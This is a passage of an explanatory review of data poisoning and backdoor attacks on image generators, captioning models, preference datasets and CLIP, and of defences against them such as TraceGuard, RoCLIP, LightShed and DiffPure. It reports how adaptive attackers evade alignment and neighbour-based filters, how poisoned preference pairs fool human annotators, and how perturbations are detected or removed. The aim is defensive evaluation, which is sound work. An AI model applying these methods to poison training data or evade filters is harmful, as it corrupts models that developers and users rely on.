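The quality filters did about as well as chance. The pictures look fine and the captions read well, and the only fault is that they don't match. The loss filter did better but would still leave about 69 of the 125 poisoned pairs for each concept. In an earlier experiment, 50 such pairs were enough for the attack to succeed 82% of the time.

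The altered pictures have a higher loss than ordinary mislabelled ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that the altered pixels cause larger updates during training, which would also explain why the pairs are more potent. Even so, the loss for more than half of them fell within the range the filter accepted.

Alignment filtering removed all the poisoned pairs, because a picture of a statue doesn't match a caption about a cat. But when the researchers simulated an adaptive attacker by altering the pictures to raise CLIP's alignment score as well as mislead the captioning model, the filter removed only 6% of them.

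That attacker knew exactly which filter the trainer used, but keeping the filter secret might not help much. Wu and colleagues also built a version of the attack for captioning models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. They didn't design it to evade the alignment filter, yet the filter removed only 13% of its poison. The filter may fail because it relies on a CLIP model, and this version misleads eight public CLIP-type encoders at once.

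### Can a trainer protect the captioning model?

A trainer can try to disrupt the hidden changes in a picture before the captioning model processes it. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the model a compressed, blurred or noisy copy of each picture and pairing the resulting caption with the original. JPEG compression stopped the mislabelling completely, with little downside. Blurring reduced the mislabelling rate to 11%, and adding noise reduced it to 26%.

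The adaptive attack, optimised to survive JPEG compression, brought the mislabelling rate back up to 89%. It also worked fairly well against the other two treatments, with rates of 42% for blur and 63% for noise. Models fine-tuned on the resulting pairs failed to draw the right concept 76–94% of the time, depending on the treatment.

A more thorough method, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. It reduced the adaptive attack's mislabelling rate to 1.7%. But it also damaged clean pictures, so the captioning model described them less accurately. The average alignment score between the original pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24. With the usual cut-off of 0.2, the trainer would lose more than a quarter of the dataset. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the purified pictures and saw a substantial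 loss of quality.

DiffPure is also slow. Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card. At that speed, purifying the 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic would take one card over 850 years. A large developer could spread the work over many faster cards, but would still have to accept worse captions.

Using several captioning models seems a more practical safeguard, since an attack on one may not work on the others. For its SANA model, Nvidia had several models caption each image, then chose among the captions at random, favouring those with high CLIP alignment scores. Wu and colleagues copied this setup with three models and varied how strongly the scores influenced the choice.

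Always picking the best-scoring caption worked worse than choosing more randomly. The adaptive attack raises the false caption's score, so the system chose a false caption for 99% of the poisoned pictures, and the image model failed 84% of the time. With a more random choice, the system mislabelled 38% of the pictures, close to the one in three expected by chance if the attack had fooled one of the three models. The image model still failed 60% of the time, compared with about 10% after fine-tuning on clean data.

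In these tests the extra models only helped to choose a caption. A trainer could instead discard pictures on which the models disagree sharply. This might work against an attack on a single model, because Wu and colleagues' standard attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on captioning models it wasn't made for. But the version built to transfer succeeded 73% and 81% of the time on two open models, and only 19% on the third. The check's effectiveness would therefore depend on including a model that differs enough from the rest.

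Microsoft's commercial captioning service mislabelled 42% of the altered pictures in Wu and colleagues' tests, and Google's mislabelled 45%. The higher figure in the abstract, over 73%, is for image models that the researchers fine-tuned on pictures that had already fooled each service. Those models failed 73–82% of the time. An attacker can select pictures the same way by submitting them to the service first. This took about five queries per picture, too few to trigger detectors that look for thousands of similar requests.

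### Poisoned preferences and a misleading AUROC

Developers also train image models on people's preferences. They show annotators two pictures for the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. Some developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then use it to score the image model's output. *The Alignment Illusion* reports that every model in its survey with a public technical report since August 2025 used preference training. Preference datasets are much smaller than the ones used for initial training, so a small number of poisoned examples matters more.

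The BadReward attack poisons the preferred picture in a preference pair. The picture looks good and fits its prompt, such as "CEO", but an encoder represents it as though it showed something else, such as a bald man. In one experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs raised the share of "CEO" pictures showing a bald person from 9% to 92%.

Human review didn't help. When three annotators compared the pictures in 120 poisoned pairs, the majority preferred the poisoned picture in 92% of them. The annotators flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs as anomalous. The study was small, but it suggests that having people recheck the preferences would mostly confirm the ones the attacker wanted.

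The researchers then tested six automatic detectors. Some used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example lies from the average, adjusted for how much the data varies in each direction. Others used an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that are soon isolated. The remaining two detectors flagged pairs that received unusual scores from a clean reward model.

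| What the detector examines | Method | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the preferred picture | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Features of the preferred picture | Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two pictures' features | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two pictures' features | Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
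| Reward for the preferred picture | Low score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two pictures' rewards | Small or reversed gap | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

An AUROC of 0.808 sounds respectable, yet that detector found only 6.4% of the poison at a false positive rate of 1%.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate:

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 R(F)\,dF$$

False positive rates below 5% cover only a twentieth of the curve's horizontal axis, so a detector that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.95. Here, recall never exceeds 23.8% in that range, which therefore contributes at most $0.05\times0.238\approx0.012$ to the AUROC of 0.808. Nearly all of the rest comes from settings that would discard more than 5% of the clean data. Few developers would want to discard that many paid human judgements for a detector that still misses most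 of the poison.

Even the 0.808 may overstate how well the detector works. The poisoned pictures came from FLUX.1, while the clean ones came from 18 different generators, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise FLUX.1's style. An attacker could remove that clue by using a wider range of generators.

The researchers' clean dataset had about 44,900 pairs, so a 2% attack adds roughly 900 poisoned ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best detector would remove about 214 of these along with 2,245 clean pairs. About 1.6% of the remaining pairs would still be poisoned. In a separate test, where the attacker also controlled the preference labels, the average shift in the reward model's scores was already at its largest when 1.5% of the data was poisoned.

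## Does comparing examples across the whole dataset work better?

Filters that judge each pair separately miss poisoned pairs that look normal on their own. But attackers usually need a group of pairs that all push the model the same way, and the group may be easier to spot than any single pair. TraceGuard, the method that Li and colleagues compared with alignment filtering, searches the whole dataset for such groups before training starts.

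### Why poisoned examples should be related

Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and suppose the attack succeeds only if the poison raises $J$ by at least $\kappa$. Li and colleagues group the poisoned examples by the pattern $z$ they share, such as a trigger word or a repeated link between two concepts, and approximate the rise as a sum:

$$\Delta J = R+\pi\sum_{z} I(z)\ge\kappa$$

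Here $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the dataset, $I(z)$ is the combined pull of the examples with pattern $z$, and $R$ is whatever the approximation leaves out. If $R$ is too small to reach $\kappa$ alone, at least one of the $m$ patterns must satisfy

$$I(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\pi m}.$$

Under this formula, halving the amount of poison therefore doubles the required pull. An attacker may be able to get around this by spreading the poison over more patterns, which raises $m$ and reduces the pull each pattern needs.

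A pattern pulls strongly when many poisoned examples share it and their gradients agree. For one layer of the model, the agreement between the gradients of examples $i$ and $j$ is a product of two similarities:

$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

For training example $i$, $h_i$ is the layer's input and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Poisoned examples with the same target should have similar $\delta$. A defender can't check this without training the model, but can estimate how similar the inputs are with a ready-made encoder such as CLIP.

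That estimate is the weak point, because the formula applies to the model in training, while TraceGuard measures relationships inside a different model, where they may not show up. Li and colleagues tested the idea by weakening five attacks without changing the amount of poison. The stronger the version of each attack, the further its examples were from the clean ones on the relationships TraceGuard measures. Alignment scores caught at most 13% of the poisoned examples in the strongest versions, at a false positive rate of 5%. These results support the argument for those five attacks, but none was designed to hide its relationships.

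### From neighbours to a list of suspects

TraceGuard runs every picture and caption through CLIP and finds the ten nearest neighbours of each. Its basic measure, Neighbor Support, is high when examples with similar pictures also have similar captions:

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

$N_x(i)$ is the set of the $k$ examples whose pictures are closest to picture $i$, and $e_y$ turns a caption into a vector. In a made-up case with four examples and $k=2$, any two dog captions have a similarity of 0.8, a dog caption and a cat caption have a similarity of 0.2, and the encoder places all four pictures among dogs.

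| Example | Caption | Nearest pictures | Neighbor Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a dog on a beach" | 2 and 3 | (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8 |
| 2 | "a puppy on grass" | 1 and 3 | (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8 |
| 3 | "a terrier in snow" | 2 and 4 | (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5 |
| 4 | "a cat on a sofa" | 1 and 3 | (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2 |

Example 4 stands out, but example 3 also loses support, only because it has a poisoned neighbour. Plentiful poison is a bigger problem. If each example has ten neighbours, eleven near-identical poisoned pairs could fill one another's neighbour lists and all score well.

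TraceGuard also calculates support in the other direction, starting from similar captions, and adds four more measures. Neighbor Disagreement compares two short walks through the dataset. One steps to a similar picture and then to a similar caption, and the other does the reverse. From example 4, the first walk leads to dogs and the second to cats. Another measure, the support gap, is the drop in similarity when an example's neighbours are found by picture but compared with it by caption, or the reverse.

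The remaining two deal with spans, short pieces of a caption. TraceGuard records how much of the dataset shares an example's most common span. It also deletes each span in turn, recalculates Neighbor Support and keeps the largest improvement. If someone added an odd trigger word to "a dog on a beach", deleting it should bring the caption closer to those of similar pictures.

Different measures detect different attacks. At a 5% false positive rate, Neighbor Disagreement alone caught 90% of the poison from Shadowcast, while span frequency caught 2%. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on systems that search for images using a picture plus some text, Neighbor Disagreement caught 9% and span frequency caught 100%.

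TraceGuard therefore builds five rankings from the six measures and counts how many of them put an example in their top 10%. It then picks the ranking whose top examples most often rank highly in the others, and decides how far down that ranking to cut. For each candidate share $p$, from 1% to 70% of the dataset, it calculates the contrast $c$, meaning the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. It chooses the share that maximises

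$$p\,(c-2),$$

provided that $c$ is at least 1. Suppose the top 5% have an average count of 4 and the rest 0.3. The score is 0.05 × 1.7, or 0.085. If widening the cut to 10% lowers the contrast to 2.2, the score drops to 0.02, so TraceGuard keeps the smaller set.

The last step revises the set of suspects. If they share a span that is rare elsewhere, TraceGuard collects every example containing it, including those far down the ranking. Otherwise, it looks for a sharp drop in one of the measures just below a small group at the top. It then removes the examples in whichever version of the set has the greatest contrast. For the MP-Nav attack, the revision raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 20% to 4%.

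### High recall, with one awkward exception

On average over the 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison, compared with 36.5% for the alignment filter, and 5.4% of the clean examples. It removed at least 90% of the poison in every set-up. In 13 set-ups, the attack measure (usually the success rate) was at most 1% for models trained on the filtered data.

Removing the right examples mattered much more than shrinking the dataset. Against BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on CLIP, TraceGuard cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 4% by discarding the examples it selected, while discarding the same number at random left the rate at 89%.

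The exception is the attack from *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP through captions. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all of them in a follow-up run cut the rate to 1.6%, so the remaining 9% had been enough to keep the attack fully effective.

### Attackers who reword, and datasets with nothing to find

Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew exactly how TraceGuard works. This attacker varied the wording of the poisoned captions, altered the pictures so that their neighbours looked more consistent, or did both.

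| Attack | Attacker's change | Success with no filter | Recall | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87% | 100% | 4% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and altered pictures | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26% | 100% | 2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 34% | 13% | 16% |

The BadCLIP++ results fit the theory well. Rewording alone didn't hide the poison, and the version of the attack that did hide it hardly worked. But for the Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings were enough to hide the poison. The filter caught 13% of the poisoned examples, which is barely better than chance because it also removed 10% of the clean data, and the attack was about as strong as before. The attack's success rate varied a lot between training runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but this doesn't affect the large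 drop in recall.

In a separate test of BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found none of the poison at any of the four poisoning rates tested below 5%, despite removing 10% of the data each time. An attacker targeting a web-scale dataset will poison far less than 5% of it. TraceGuard's failure here is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where it found all the poison even though only about 0.3% of the dataset was poisoned, judging by the removal figures. The separate test drew fresh samples of clean and poisoned examples, so the method may be very sensitive to which examples are in the dataset.

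When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on datasets containing no poison, it still removed 5–10% of the examples from single-source datasets and 20% from a mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. TraceGuard removes clean examples partly because it always has to remove something. If no candidate share has enough contrast, its first selection falls back on the smallest share, 1%. A trainer therefore can't treat a removal as evidence of an attack. Web-scraped data comes from many sources, so its losses may be closer to the mixture's.

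The choice of encoder may be the most serious weakness. All the main results used one version of CLIP. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other encoders. Averaged over the 19 attacks, their figures give a recall of 67%, 72%, 63% and 28%, compared with 98.4% for the original. With one of these four, recall on BadCLIP++ fell to 1%. TraceGuard's rules may therefore work better with its default encoder than with encoders in general.

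### What carries over to image generators

None of the 19 set-ups involved training an image generator, so the recall figures don't apply directly to text-to-image models. But TraceGuard works on the data before training, so a developer could run it unchanged on a text-to-image dataset. The argument about shared gradients also applies to diffusion models.

The method should work reasonably well on ordinary mislabelled pairs, since pictures of cats under dog captions have conflicting neighbours. It should also work on backdoors that repeat a rare trigger in many captions. Nightshade is harder to detect because its hidden changes target the generator's own encoder, so CLIP may still place a poisoned picture of a dog near other pictures and captions of dogs. Measuring neighbours in the generator's latent space might reveal the poison, but Li and colleagues didn't try this. The altered pictures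 that Wu and colleagues used against captioning models may be even harder to detect, because some of them also mislead CLIP-type encoders, in which case both the picture and the caption would have cat neighbours.

Running time is a smaller obstacle. The largest dataset, with about 592,000 examples, took roughly three to four hours to process. If running time grew in proportion to dataset size, LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs would take about five months on the same machine. A large developer could shorten this by using more machines.

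### Can the encoder that does the filtering be trusted?

TraceGuard and the alignment filter both rely on a CLIP model, which also learns from scraped pairs and so can be poisoned too. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on 3 million image–caption pairs. With three poisoned pairs, the models put a chosen picture in the attacker's category 40% of the time. A backdoor triggered by a small checkered patch in the corner of a picture took about 300 poisoned pairs and succeeded 50% of the time.

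Removing duplicates wouldn't have helped much. The poisoned pairs can repeat the same picture, but a little added noise makes each copy different.

CLIP is easy to poison partly because of how it learns. Training moves its representation of each picture closer to that picture's caption and further from the other captions in the batch. The captions aren't limited to a fixed list of labels, so a few false ones can greatly change how CLIP represents a single picture without affecting the rest.

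A backdoored CLIP would make a poor filter. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78 to one another, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. Their embeddings were also close to that of the attacker's chosen text. If a trainer filtered data with that model, any picture with the patch could pass as a good match for that text. This scenario is hypothetical and would require two successful attacks, one on the filter and one on the generator's data. But a developer who trains a CLIP model on a scraped dataset and then uses it to filter the same dataset would let an attacker carry out both attacks at once. An encoder trained on unrelated data is safer.

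The experiments mostly targeted CLIP's image encoder, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. Carlini and Terzis report that they could also attack the text encoder. More recent attacks are no weaker. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) reports average success rates above 96% for three backdoors on undefended models.

### Training CLIP to resist poison

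Some defences change how CLIP trains, so that it learns less from poisoned pairs even if they stay in the dataset. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) proposes RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of captions about 2% the size of the dataset. On every third pass through the data, RoCLIP pairs each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A picture of a deer with a false caption about a truck will probably get another caption about deer, while a clean picture usually gets one close to its original. RoCLIP also crops, recolours and blurs the pictures at random, and swaps or deletes words in the captions.

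On a million pairs, RoCLIP cut the success of attacks on single pictures from 93.75% to 12.5%, or from 15 of 16 pictures to two. Backdoor success fell from 78% to zero. Accuracy without extra training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell from 9.6% with ordinary CLIP to 6.6% with RoCLIP, although Yang and colleagues describe the two models' accuracy as similar. In a smaller experiment, the random changes to pictures and captions provided most of the protection, cutting backdoor success from 42% to 0.3% without the pool. RoCLIP remained effective in the one adaptive test, which used similar-looking categories such as dogs and cats.

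*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) instead uses outside knowledge from a language model, which lists features that each caption implies, such as paws or fur for a dog. The defence trains CLIP to attend less to parts of the picture that match none of these features. It also gives less weight to pairs that match badly overall, such as a picture of a dog with a caption about a boat.

Ishmam and Thomas tested Semantic Shield on two fairly small caption datasets. On one of them, a patch backdoor had put the attacker's caption first in 91% of searches, and Semantic Shield reduced that to 0.9%. It also cut the success rate of two backdoors made of faint noise from 100% to zero, with little loss of performance in ordinary searches. The tests assumed an attacker who didn't know the model's design or settings. Ishmam and Thomas also note that the method may struggle with charts and abstract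 text, and that a caption could attack the language model itself.

Li and colleagues later retested both methods against a wider set of attacks, with much less encouraging results. The table shows by how many percentage points each defence reduced the attack's success rate. A minus sign means the success rate rose.

| Attack | RoCLIP | Semantic Shield | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 15.4 | 7.7 | 37.5 |
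| Attack on single pictures | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| BadCLIP | 0 | 19.0 | 69.7 |
| BadCLIP++ | 85.4 | 27.0 | 88.2 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 92.9 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

RoCLIP stopped the caption attack that had defeated TraceGuard, although the model's ordinary performance fell by almost 18 points. But it did nothing against attacks on single pictures, which its designers had reported stopping almost completely. The new tests used 100,000 pairs instead of a million, and the size of the steps between figures in the first row suggests about a dozen test cases or fewer. Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Even with these caveats, neither training method looks dependable against attacks its designers hadn't tried.

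Repairing CLIP after it has learned a backdoor isn't reliable either. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports that two backdoors still succeeded 84.5% and 89.6% of the time after repair by fine-tuning, and that its own attack was even more stable.

### Is there a defence with a provable guarantee?

A certified defence comes with a proof that an attacker can't change a given output without controlling more than a certain number of training examples. For attacks within that limit, such a proof would end the cycle of new filters and new evasions. No one appears to have demonstrated a certified defence for a text-to-image model.

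The best-known approach for classifiers, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. One added example can corrupt only one part, and so only one vote. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the attacker has to corrupt at least

$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

models. With 1,000 models and a vote of 700 to 200, it would take at least 250 poisoned examples to change the answer.

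Image generators don't fit this scheme. Models trained on different parts of the data would draw different dogs, all of them acceptable, so there would be no matching outputs to count as votes. A classifier could label the pictures so that the models vote on labels, but the guarantee would then cover only the label. The nearest result for a generative system is for text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a voting method that calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make a language model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. The method can count votes because text models choose from a fixed vocabulary at each step.

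Some papers with relevant-sounding titles address other problems. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) uses a diffusion model to clean the training pictures, but its guarantee is for a classifier. *ProTIP* (2024) examines text-to-image models under random perturbations, not poisoned training data. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect training, is another possible defence. According to *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), it gives statistical guarantees in limited settings.

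Voting would work poorly against web-scale poisoning even if someone solved the counting problem. A developer would have to train hundreds of image generators. Even with 1,000 of them, the guarantee could never cover more than 500 poisoned examples, whereas buying expired domains could have given an attacker control of around 40,000 images for 60 dollars a year.

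## Can hidden changes to the pixels be detected or removed?

Trainers have no provable guarantee against poisoning, so if they suspect hidden changes to the pixels, they have to detect or remove them. Researchers have built several tools that can do this, mostly to test the protection that artists add with Glaze, Mist or Nightshade. A tool that removes an attacker's poison can usually remove an artist's protection too.

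### How a change nobody sees can move a picture

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and an encoder combines all of them. Suppose one feature of the picture is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights $w_i$, and an attacker may change each number by at most a tiny amount $b$. If $\delta_i$ is the change to number $i$, the attacker can move the feature by as much as

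$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le b}\sum_i w_i\delta_i=b\sum_i|w_i|.$$

To get there, the attacker raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one. Each change is invisible, but they all move the feature in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all equally large, they typically move the feature about $\sqrt{786{,}432}\approx 887$ times less. Real encoders are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for very small changes they behave roughly like one.

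Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, distinguish two main ways of choosing the changes. An encoder attack picks an unrelated target image $x_g$ and looks for changes that make the original image $x$ encode like the target:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x_g)\rVert^2\quad\text{with every }|\delta_i|\le b$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder that compresses an image into its latent. A diffuser attack changes the pixels to make the denoising network's noise prediction as bad as possible.

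Nightshade and Glaze both pull a picture towards a target image, which shows a different concept in Nightshade and the artist's own picture in another style in Glaze. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain that Glaze avoids styles too close to the artist's, which would protect poorly, and styles too far away, which would leave visible marks. Mist disrupts the denoising process instead, and its marks tend to be easier to see.

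The hidden changes have a regular structure because they have to follow the encoder's weights and the content of the picture. Random noise wouldn't work because it would cancel out. Martin and colleagues found this structure in the changes made by both Glaze and Nightshade. The changes had low entropy, meaning they were fairly predictable, and their energy lay along the same dominant frequency directions as the picture's own.

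Martin and colleagues also found that applying one protection after another made the changes easier to detect. This is a drawback for artists who use both Nightshade and Glaze. One artist told Scientific American that she applies them to each piece in that order, as Ben Zhao, one of the tools' makers, recommends.

### Compressing a picture or redrawing it

JPEG compression represents small blocks of a picture as mixtures of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Much of a hidden perturbation is fine detail, so compression weakens it. But Styborski and colleagues found that compression alone didn't let a model learn properly from poisoned pictures. It did make other defences work much better when applied before them. JPEG compression also failed in the captioning experiments once the attacker planned for it.

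Adding noise isn't enough either, because the added noise mostly cancels out in the encoder's sums and the attacker's shift remains. Glaze's makers also say that cropping, resizing, compressing or adding noise to a picture doesn't break the protection.

In noisy upscaling, the user adds random noise to the picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures and fills in missing detail. The upscaler replaces many of the altered pixels with pixels it generates. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that low-effort, ready-made methods like this defeat popular protection tools, which therefore provide "a false sense of security". The attack worked on Glaze 1.1, Mist and a similar tool, Anti-DreamBooth. In an example using one artist's work, Hönig and colleagues still got almost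 perfect imitations with Glaze 2.0.

Glaze's makers confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They objected that the upscaler discards the artist's pixels along with the protection, which particularly damages faces, textured art and high-contrast work. However, their first tests used their own version of the upscaler, and they later acknowledged that the original researchers' code produced better images. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are the easiest to clean, and they are also where Glaze's changes are most visible.

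The makers then released Glaze 2.1, with changes meant to resist noisy upscaling. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a remover trained on pictures protected by that version and reports promising early results.

An earlier method, IMPRESS, searches for a picture that is close to the protected one but changes little when a diffusion model's encoder and decoder process it. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), members of the Glaze team report that it had little effect for artists other than well-known historical ones. A model that can already imitate Van Gogh can do so even if the cleaning fails, so a fair test of a cleaning method needs an artist the model can't already imitate.

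### An ordinary image model and the instruction to denoise

Removing a perturbation no longer takes a specialised tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-to-image models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". They used four open diffusion models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o image generator.

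A diffusion model used this way encodes the picture, adds some noise to the latent and removes noise step by step, guided by the prompt. A setting called strength controls how much noise the model adds, from none at 0 to enough at 1 to erase the picture completely. A higher strength destroys more of the perturbation but may also change the picture, such as by giving a portrait a different face.

Pleimling and colleagues ran eight case studies covering six protection schemes, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes and style imitation. They report that their method beat specialised removal tools in all four case studies that included one. In a study with human judges, it cleaned pictures protected with Mist well and preserved their style and content. Larger and more advanced models generally did better, possibly because newer models have different encoders, which the perturbation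 wasn't designed to fool.

The four case studies with no specialised method to compare against used the best of eight prompt combinations for each model. This makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because someone without the unprotected original couldn't tell which prompt worked best. None of the eight case studies involved poison meant to corrupt a base model, so the results don't directly show how well the method would clean Nightshade pictures.

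The researchers also tried to make two of the schemes survive the image-to-image model by including that model in the process that generates the perturbation. The model still removed the perturbation easily. They suggest hiding future perturbations in a picture's coarse patterns, which redrawing is more likely to preserve. But the one scheme they tested that already does this, a watermark called VINE, failed when they cropped the picture by just 0.7%.

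The main drawback of redrawing for a trainer is the computation it takes, because a diffusion model has to process every picture in the dataset, including the vast majority that nobody has altered. Redrawing may also replace real detail with detail the model generates. It therefore makes more sense for a small fine-tuning set than for hundreds of millions of scraped pictures.

### LightShed learns what the perturbation looks like

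*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that damage by first checking whether a picture needs cleaning. Because anyone can download the protection tools, the researchers could run pictures through them to make as many poisoned examples as they needed. They then trained a network to recognise what the tools had added.

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. An ordinary autoencoder reproduces the picture. LightShed's encoder instead suppresses the picture's content, and its decoder reconstructs only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. The next step, as Martin and colleagues describe it, is to calculate the entropy of that reconstruction:

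$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the reconstruction's pixels that have the value $v$. For an untouched picture the network should find almost nothing to reconstruct. If every pixel of the output is zero, $H=0$. If half the pixels are zero, a quarter have one positive value and a quarter have one negative value, $H=1.5$. LightShed flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold, then subtracts the reconstruction:

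$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

A perturbation is more regular than a picture, so it has lower entropy and the network can learn to reconstruct it. It is still flagged as high-entropy because the comparison there is with a blank output, which has even less entropy.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. An attacker had to plant only about 190 Nightshade pictures for 100 to get past the alignment filter, but would have to plant 500,000 for 100 to get past LightShed at that detection rate.

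A detector that makes no mistakes on 1,000 clean pictures could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 1.8 million good pictures across LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs. The trainer would still lose far fewer good pictures than with the alignment filter.

The bigger uncertainty is how well LightShed works on perturbations unlike those it was trained on. Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained model generalises across perturbation techniques. But LightShed needs examples to train on, and an attacker who builds a private tool gives the defender none. An attacker who has a copy of LightShed can also adjust the perturbation until the entropy falls below the threshold.

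Such an attacker would face a trade-off, since a perturbation still needs enough structure to change the encoder's output. Martin and colleagues see LightShed's success as a reason to explore less regular perturbations, spread unevenly across the image. The main open question for both sides is whether these can evade detection without becoming weak or visible.

Removal also seems less reliable than detection. In Pleimling and colleagues' study with human judges, image-to-image models cleaned Mist-protected pictures significantly better than LightShed did. The two papers share an author, Murtuza Jadliwala, so the criticism doesn't come only from rivals. A trainer worried about poison can avoid the problem by discarding the flagged pictures instead of repairing them.

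### Training around the poison

Safe-Zone Training, proposed by Styborski and colleagues, leaves most of the perturbation in the pictures and changes how the model learns from them. It is designed for textual inversion, which teaches a model a new concept from a few pictures by adding a made-up word, such as R*, and adjusting only the vector that represents it. The rest of the model stays frozen, so poisoned pictures can damage only that vector.

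The researchers located the damage by replacing a word's vector with random ones and measuring how much the noise prediction changed in each part of the picture. They found the resulting maps more accurate than cross-attention maps. For the prompt "a puppy wearing a hat", the cross-attention maps were active mostly for the marker at the start of the text. The text encoder mixes information between words before the cross-attention step, which blurs the cross-attention maps for single words.

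The new maps for R* outlined the object after 500 training steps on clean pictures. After training on poisoned pictures, they were noisy and spread well beyond the object, because the poison had interfered with the model's learning of it.

The damage also depended on the noise level. The researchers compared 1,000 clean pictures with 1,000 poisoned by a diffuser attack, at 21 noise levels. The poison raised the loss at low and middle levels but left it unchanged at high ones, where the noisy latent is nearly all noise and predicting the noise is easy whatever the picture shows. An attacker trying to maximise the average loss gains almost nothing at high levels, so the perturbation concentrates on roughly the first 600 of the 1,000 levels.

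Safe-Zone Training combines three measures. It compresses the pictures with JPEG, trains only at high noise levels, and ignores errors outside the object. With $M$ as a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $t_0$ as the lowest noise level allowed, the training loss can be written as

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t\ge t_0}\left[\lVert M\odot(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y)))\rVert^2\right],$$

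where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the compressed picture, $y$ is a prompt containing R*, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry.

Choosing $t_0$ involves a trade-off. Training at the highest levels is safe, but the model learns very little about R* there because the gradients it learns from also shrink towards zero.

Styborski and colleagues report that the method outperformed several established defences against six kinds of poison and matched ordinary textual inversion on clean pictures. It also avoids the slow step of redrawing every picture with a diffusion model.

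The explanation is less convincing for encoder attacks such as Glaze. These attacks don't use noise levels to compute their changes, so there is no particular reason to expect the high levels to be unaffected. If the latent of a dog image resembles that of a cat, it may still resemble a cat's coarse outline under heavy noise. For these attacks, the reported success across all six poisons is better evidence that the method works than the theory about noise levels is.

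The method would be hard to extend to a base model. Scraped pictures often have no single object to mask, and a model that never trained at low noise levels wouldn't learn to produce fine detail.

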